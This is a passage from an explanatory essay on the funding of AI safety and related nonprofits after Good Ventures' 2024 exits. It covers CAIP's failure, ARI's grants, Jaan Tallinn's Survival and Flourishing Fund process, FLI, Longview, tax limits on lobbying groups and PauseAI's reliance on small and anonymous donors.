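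This is the best-supported explanation, partly because Williams had started with a different one and had little to gain by changing his mind. Some of Green-Lowe's appeal is consistent with it. He wrote that in 2024 he had been hiring suitable people as quickly as he could find them, and that an experiment with lower salaries had attracted candidates with "serious and obvious problems". The main weakness is that Williams did not name the people who persuaded him. Some may have worked for or advised funders, which would have given them their own reasons to blame the applicant.

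The departures also fit the timing better than the other explanations. Thomas Larsen, who co-founded CAIP, left in spring 2024, less than a year after the group started. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that CAIP could succeed in the short time he thought was left before someone built superhuman AI. He also preferred research and writing to the work CAIP needed.

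One forum user guessed that CAIP had raised money easily because people in AI safety knew and trusted Larsen. In the discussion that followed, Green-Lowe came to see Larsen's departure as one of the most important parts of the story, though he thought funders had relied on it far too heavily. He has a point, because a founder can lose faith in Congress without judging the colleagues who stay. But a team member who left told Williams that they were "not excited about our team", as well as less hopeful about Congress.

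A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had worked at CAIP until February 2024. Green-Lowe asked him repeatedly why CAIP was not a priority for the fund. The manager said only that political advocacy generally seemed unpromising to him and that CAIP did not seem to be getting the results he wanted. He offered several times to write out his objections in more detail but never did.

### How Americans for Responsible Innovation got funded

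A blanket aversion to advocacy among donors can't explain why CAIP failed, because Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also lobbies Congress about AI, did get funding. Open Philanthropy gave ARI $3 million in general support in August 2024, two months after Good Ventures announced that it was leaving some areas. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a forum post that drew on Williams's account, reports that ARI had received large Open Philanthropy grants for both its 501(c)(4) and its 501(c)(3) work.

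ARI may still have been an exception. By one count, only three of the 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 were for policy work, and none went to a group that could lobby on a large scale. But funders don't publish every grant, and they have particular reasons not to publicize political ones.

ARI focused more than CAIP on moderate bills that already had broad support, such as those funding voluntary guidelines from the standards agency NIST or a national pool of computing power for academics. CAIP endorsed similar bills but did not want to spend much time on them. It saw itself as one of the few groups willing to demand mandatory rules and speak openly about catastrophe, so it had deliberately chosen the position that a cautious donor would find hardest to defend.

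Both groups had people who knew Congress, but their leaders had very different backgrounds. ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman who already had connections that CAIP had to build from nothing. Green-Lowe is a Harvard-trained lawyer who had worked on product safety cases and helped homeless shelters comply with federal rules. He had no formal leadership experience before he took over CAIP, and by his own account he often deferred to his lobbyists on tactics. Williams thought funders expected the leaders of advocacy groups to be at "super-star level". By that standard, ARI had a clear advantage regardless of what it lobbied for.

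ARI had both the better-connected leader and the more moderate message, so a donor would have preferred it whether they were looking for political skill or afraid of embarrassment. In its rejection letter to CAIP, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its ability to sell them. This suggests that skill was the concern, though rejection letters often include some praise. A well-connected group that wanted the same mandatory audits as CAIP would be a better test of how much the message mattered, but when Williams wrote his account, he knew of no advocacy group still promoting legislation that strong.

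## Where affected organisations looked for other money

Organisations that Good Ventures would not fund had few other places to ask for a large grant, and the donors they found had much less to give. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, does the sort of work Good Ventures is willing to fund. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That grant was two thirds the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round.

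### Jaan Tallinn's fund

Tallinn gave more through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) after FTX failed. The rounds in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024, though $9.6 million of the 2023 total came through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the 2025 total at $34.3 million, well above SFF's forecast of $10 million to $20 million. Grantees could hardly have planned around totals that varied this much.

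Cryptocurrency prices also affect how much Tallinn gives. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations had funded $51 million of grants in 2024, more than twice the total of SFF's rounds that year. He had pledged to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That price was $2,100, so he owed at least $42 million. The five-year pledge ended in 2024, but he has continued to give.

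Tallinn leaves much of the choosing to outside evaluators, twelve of them in 2025. Each evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding, and revises the estimates after talking to the others. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he would gain by letting each evaluator direct another dollar, and software combines the two sets into recommended grants. He can still make adjustments at the end, so he has the last word. But an applicant doesn't need to win over everyone. In 2025 the evaluators worked in a Main Track and two smaller ones, Freedom and Fairness, and some grants came almost entirely from one track:

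| Grantee | Total recommended | Part that depended on other donations | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 | Freedom |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $500,000 | Main |
| RAND's technology and security centre | $1,022,000 | $22,000 | Freedom |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | None | Main and Freedom |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | None | Main |
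| Encode | $516,000 | None | Freedom |

The Main Track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. Two of the track's six evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, so recusals may explain the low figure.

SFF's list includes organisations doing work that Good Ventures had excluded or approached with caution, such as Lightcone, which is part of the rationality community, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Tallinn also supported RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got a recommendation of $756,000. Senator Cruz had attacked both in 2024.

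The process has drawbacks for applicants. A round takes six to eight months, and evaluators are required only to skim each application. The evaluators also change from round to round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns past grantees that an earlier grant does not guarantee another.

About $9.7 million, or 28%, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 total was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only as other people give. At a match of 50 cents per dollar, a grantee has to raise $200,000 elsewhere to collect a $100,000 pledge. Applicants who agreed to matching pledges got a boost in the evaluation. Tallinn introduced the pledges to help applicants raise more elsewhere, because competition for SFF's money was so strong. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also recommends grants beyond what he was willing to fund, which SFF hopes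 other donors will make.

### The Future of Life Institute and the Navigation Fund

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is both a campaigner and a funder. In 2023 it published a widely signed open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. According to its *Finances* page, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other organisations and $5.8 million on its own media and outreach.

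FLI owes most of its independence to cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, values the gift at $665.8 million, though the amount FLI could spend depended on the sale price. FLI uses part of the money as an endowment, and Buterin has no role in its decisions. FLI can therefore support an outspoken campaign without considering whether its main donor would object, which is the arrangement Habryka had wanted Good Ventures to create. Encode, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, has received a fairly large grant from FLI.

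An endowment can run down, however. FLI did little fundraising in 2025 and drew on its reserves to cover the spending that exceeded its income. A policy group that takes FLI's money also becomes associated with a funder that openly campaigns on the same issue, which an organisation trying to look neutral in Washington might not want.

Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund is willing to support insect welfare and digital minds, two areas that Good Ventures left or stayed out of in 2024. The fund also appears large enough to affect total giving. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) first concluded that grants from EA funders had been falling since 2022. Readers pointed to a broader comparison, which found that giving had risen between 2023 and 2024, mainly because of the Navigation Fund and Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations. Jacco added more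 data and withdrew the conclusion.

But some groups did not benefit from the growth in the total. Another reader asked where the money was going, because several well-known groups working on catastrophic risks other than AI had shrunk. One of them, ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had made severe cuts. SFF's 2025 round recommended $30,000 for it.

### Donors who take advice

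Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025. Little of this came through its public fund. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave that fund $1.5 million, about $690 each on average, and that the money paid for six grants. Donors who give more than $100,000 can join private funds for frontier AI, digital sentience or nuclear weapons policy.

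Longview sends reports on the private funds only to their donors. It says this allows it to support projects that are confidential or more ambitious, with less certain results. This might appeal to donors worried about publicity and to grantees whose work publicity would harm. Longview is still selective, though. It supported US policy advocacy in 2025 but turned down the Center for AI Policy.

One commenter on Longview's appeal objected to funding digital minds research for reasons unrelated to reputation. He endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but felt "only barely positive" about the kind of work he expected the Digital Sentience Fund to support. He worried that it would draw people into asking whether today's AI systems are conscious, when he thought decisions about the far future mattered much more. The fund's manager replied that he shared the long-term goal, and that broader research on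 digital minds and field-building were among the best ways to reach it. An applicant with a respectable project and a sympathetic funder can still lose out because of a disagreement like this.

Coefficient Giving also works with donors other than Good Ventures, usually those who want advice on giving at least $1 million a year. Some join a pooled fund, while others add money to an existing programme or ask for individual recommendations. Berger wrote that these donors supplied about 15% of the money Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024.

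Little of that 15% may have been available to the groups Good Ventures had dropped. Coefficient's first pooled fund raised $104 million, some of it from Good Ventures, to fight lead poisoning. Berger also wrote that partners had their own causes and "different preferences and limitations", and that Coefficient could not treat their money as interchangeable. For example, a program officer who liked a wild animal project would have to find a partner who wanted to fund that work. Coefficient's grants database generally leaves out partners' grants, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

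### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities studies animal welfare, AI and how to compare the interests of different kinds of minds. One staff member said that grants from Good Ventures for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of the organisation's work over the previous 18 months, including its publications on shrimp and farmed insects.

The Navigation Fund agreed to support the insect work through 2026. Rethink Priorities found no such commitment for its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals. It raised some money to replace the digital minds funding that the staff member believed it had lost, but nothing long-term. The staff member saw donor interest for the next year or two but worried about the years after that. This uncertainty harms research even when the current year's budget is safe, because few experienced researchers will take up a new speciality for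 a job that might disappear in 12 months.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has helped a little. Its 2025 round recommended $166,000 for Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team, which works on questions about different minds, and $28,000 for its AI Strategy Team. SFF lists Rethink Priorities as receiving almost $1.1 million, but the rest was for two other groups that use it as a legal host. The $166,000 was general support, so the Worldview Investigation Team could spend it on digital minds or other work.

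In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added a separate round for animal welfare, partly to fund work that its earlier rounds had seldom supported. SFF wrote that it was "highly confident that animals are sentient" and expected to give between $2 million and $4 million. It invited applications on topics from alternative proteins to communication between species, so research on invertebrates would compete with much more popular causes. SFF expected to announce the results by the end of November and pay the grants by the end of March 2027. Even a successful applicant could wait three months for the money after the Navigation Fund's commitment ran out.

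Good Ventures' reopening in October 2025 improved the funding outlook for work on digital minds, but apparently not for work on wild animals and invertebrates. By 2026 the EA Animal Welfare Fund was telling animal advocates that funding had already increased and that they should prepare for more. If the fund is right, Rethink Priorities might find new donors for its wild animal and invertebrate work, though more money for animal welfare could easily go to chickens and pigs.

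### Why lobbying groups need individual donors

Tax law makes it harder for US lobbying groups to replace a large donor, because gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents for every dollar given, a $100,000 gift to a 501(c)(3) costs the donor $65,000. A 501(c)(4) would receive only $65,000 at the same cost to the donor.

Foundations face stricter rules than individuals. A private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying has to pay a penalty tax. A foundation can fund a 501(c)(4)'s charitable work, such as research or education, but has to monitor how the group spends the money. Many donor-advised funds and employers' matching programmes don't give to 501(c)(4)s at all. One estimate is that these restrictions put about 38% of US giving out of reach.

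A group can avoid some of this by becoming a 501(c)(3), but it then has to limit its lobbying. Under the test that many charities choose, it may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, with total lobbying capped at $1 million. The Center for AI Policy needed $1.6 million a year, so its limit would have been $230,000, about a seventh of its budget.

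This leaves individuals who are willing to give without a deduction. The Secure AI Project, which was raising money for 2026 and 2027, wanted donations of any size from individuals because they would show that it had broad support. Several hundred small donors may reassure a politician who suspects that a group speaks for one billionaire.

Small donors have trouble judging lobbyists, however. Good lobbying is often confidential, and the Center for AI Policy, for example, would not name the congressional offices that had accepted its edits. Someone giving $500 probably can't ask for details in private, as a foundation can. Private advice is mostly for people giving much more, and Longview's starts at $100,000. Donors without it may have to rely on recommendations on a forum, where the people who know most about a group often have ties to it.

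Individuals can also give to candidates and political action committees. One forum user who offers donors private advice thought the best of these opportunities were about five times as effective as the best 501(c)(4)s. But he warned that the donations are public. A donor who fears political retribution might accept the less effective option to keep their name out of the records.

### PauseAI, which had no grant to lose

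PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. It organises protests, trains volunteers and lobbies politicians. Unlike Lightcone or Rethink Priorities, it appears never to have had a Good Ventures grant, so it lost no funding directly in the 2024 exits. It says it has run on less than $600,000 in total since it began in 2023, while building groups in more than 15 countries. It is also absent from SFF's 2025 list, though the list is incomplete and PauseAI may not have applied. But SFF did support MIRI, which also wants a halt.

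PauseAI lists donations, merchandise and grants as its sources of income. In December 2025, it set out to raise €21,000 for ten volunteer stipends of €2,100 each, with a few supporters matching what others gave. The smallest budget in its funding plan is €200,000. One volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, initiated and funded a conference in Brussels in February 2026, which included a day at the European Parliament.

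PauseAI's British branch shows how fragile this funding is. The branch costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI's international organisation paid all of that until mid-2026, when national branches became responsible for raising their own money. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the branch had secured no funding beyond that point. Soon afterwards, the branch's director said that individuals had given about £5,000, enough to run it for less than three weeks. The international organisation's money was due to run out in October.

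PauseAI UK could point to its open letter criticising Google DeepMind, which more than 60 British politicians had signed, and to a London march it helped to organise, which about 300 people had joined. It tries to look moderate, with a measured tone and an absolute commitment to non-violence. This doesn't prove that marches change policy, but donors can't reasonably dismiss the group as protesters with no access to politicians.

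Fear of embarrassment is only one possible reason donors refused PauseAI. In a 2026 appeal, PauseAI listed what it thought were the strongest objections to its work: public opinion has little influence on AI policy, a large enough movement is impossible to build in time, the movement might drift or polarise the issue, and governments will never agree to a pause. These objections all concern whether the strategy would work or backfire. One reader of the appeal thought donors could not judge PauseAI without considering PauseAI US, a separate organisation with a similar name, and that the appeal should have been more candid about their shared history. PauseAI replied that it would say more later. The two organisations have different leaders, but a donor could still worry about being blamed for both.

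There is better evidence of reputational caution among the people who do want to give. PauseAI UK has said that much of the money available to it is offered only if the donor can remain publicly anonymous. It suggested several legitimate reasons. For example, employees of AI companies might fear retaliation at work, and donors who also fund think tanks might know that those think tanks don't want to be associated with protesters.

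PauseAI UK decided to accept gifts from publicly anonymous donors if its board knows who they are. It collects basic details from anyone giving more than £1,000. Above £10,000, it also asks where the money came from and whether the donor has major financial interests in AI. The board applies similar checks to advisers who recommend large gifts, because they can have as much influence as donors. PauseAI UK acknowledged that anonymity was "a bit embarrassing" for a campaign trying to make a pause look like common sense. Because of its political work, it is not a registered charity, so it has a tax problem similar to that of American lobbying groups.

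### Shared blame or a new dependence

Moskovitz had hoped that more donors would share both the criticism and the work of answering it, and they have taken on some of that work. When a reader challenged Longview's digital sentience grants, for example, the fund's manager defended them in public rather than Moskovitz.

Criticism has been harder to spread among donors than funding. Tallinn's money also supports METR, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round, according to Longterm Wiki. A critic could accuse him of the same conflict of interest as Moskovitz. Yet Cruz named Moskovitz in 2024, and the 2026 post about METR criticised the foundation that holds Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Critics have an obvious reason to focus on the largest and best-known donor, and they cannot name anonymous ones.

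Having more donors helps grantees, but a few donors may still supply most of the money. In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, more than half of them for the first time, and SFF added $1.6 million. Early in 2026 MIRI received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz, whose foundation had stopped funding the rationalist community. The appeal was one of the most successful by a rationalist organisation, but Moskovitz supplied 61% of the $16.3 million total and the 350 people supplied 11%.

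The replacement donors are also less independent of one another than they look. Tallinn sits on the five-member board of the Future of Life Institute, which says he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb all have ties to cryptocurrency. MIRI thought falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced what it raised, because donors with such ties had given it substantial support in boom years. A long slump could leave several funders with less to give at once, and groups that Good Ventures excludes would have few other sources of money.

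AI company shares are another source of money, and employees have begun to donate some of it. *my 2025 donations so far* describes about $460,000 in gifts by someone who had sold OpenAI shares. The donor gave $360,000 of their own money, more than ten times what they had given in any earlier year, and the other $100,000 came from Manifund, a platform that lets individuals choose grants. Besides Lightcone, the gifts supported a researcher with an unusual theory of how AI might develop ($100,000) and Palladium magazine's writing on governance ($15,000). A donor of this size can fund odd projects without putting hundreds of other grantees at risk.

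Most employees can give on this scale only when they can sell their shares, and in 2026 much of the field was still waiting for the big AI companies to go public. Lobbying groups may receive less of the money than research groups, because many donor-advised funds, where employees can put their shares in return for a tax deduction, will not give to a 501(c)(4). FLI refuses donations from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, though its published rule does not mention their employees. Other grantees will have to decide whether to accept money whose value depends on the companies they want to restrain.
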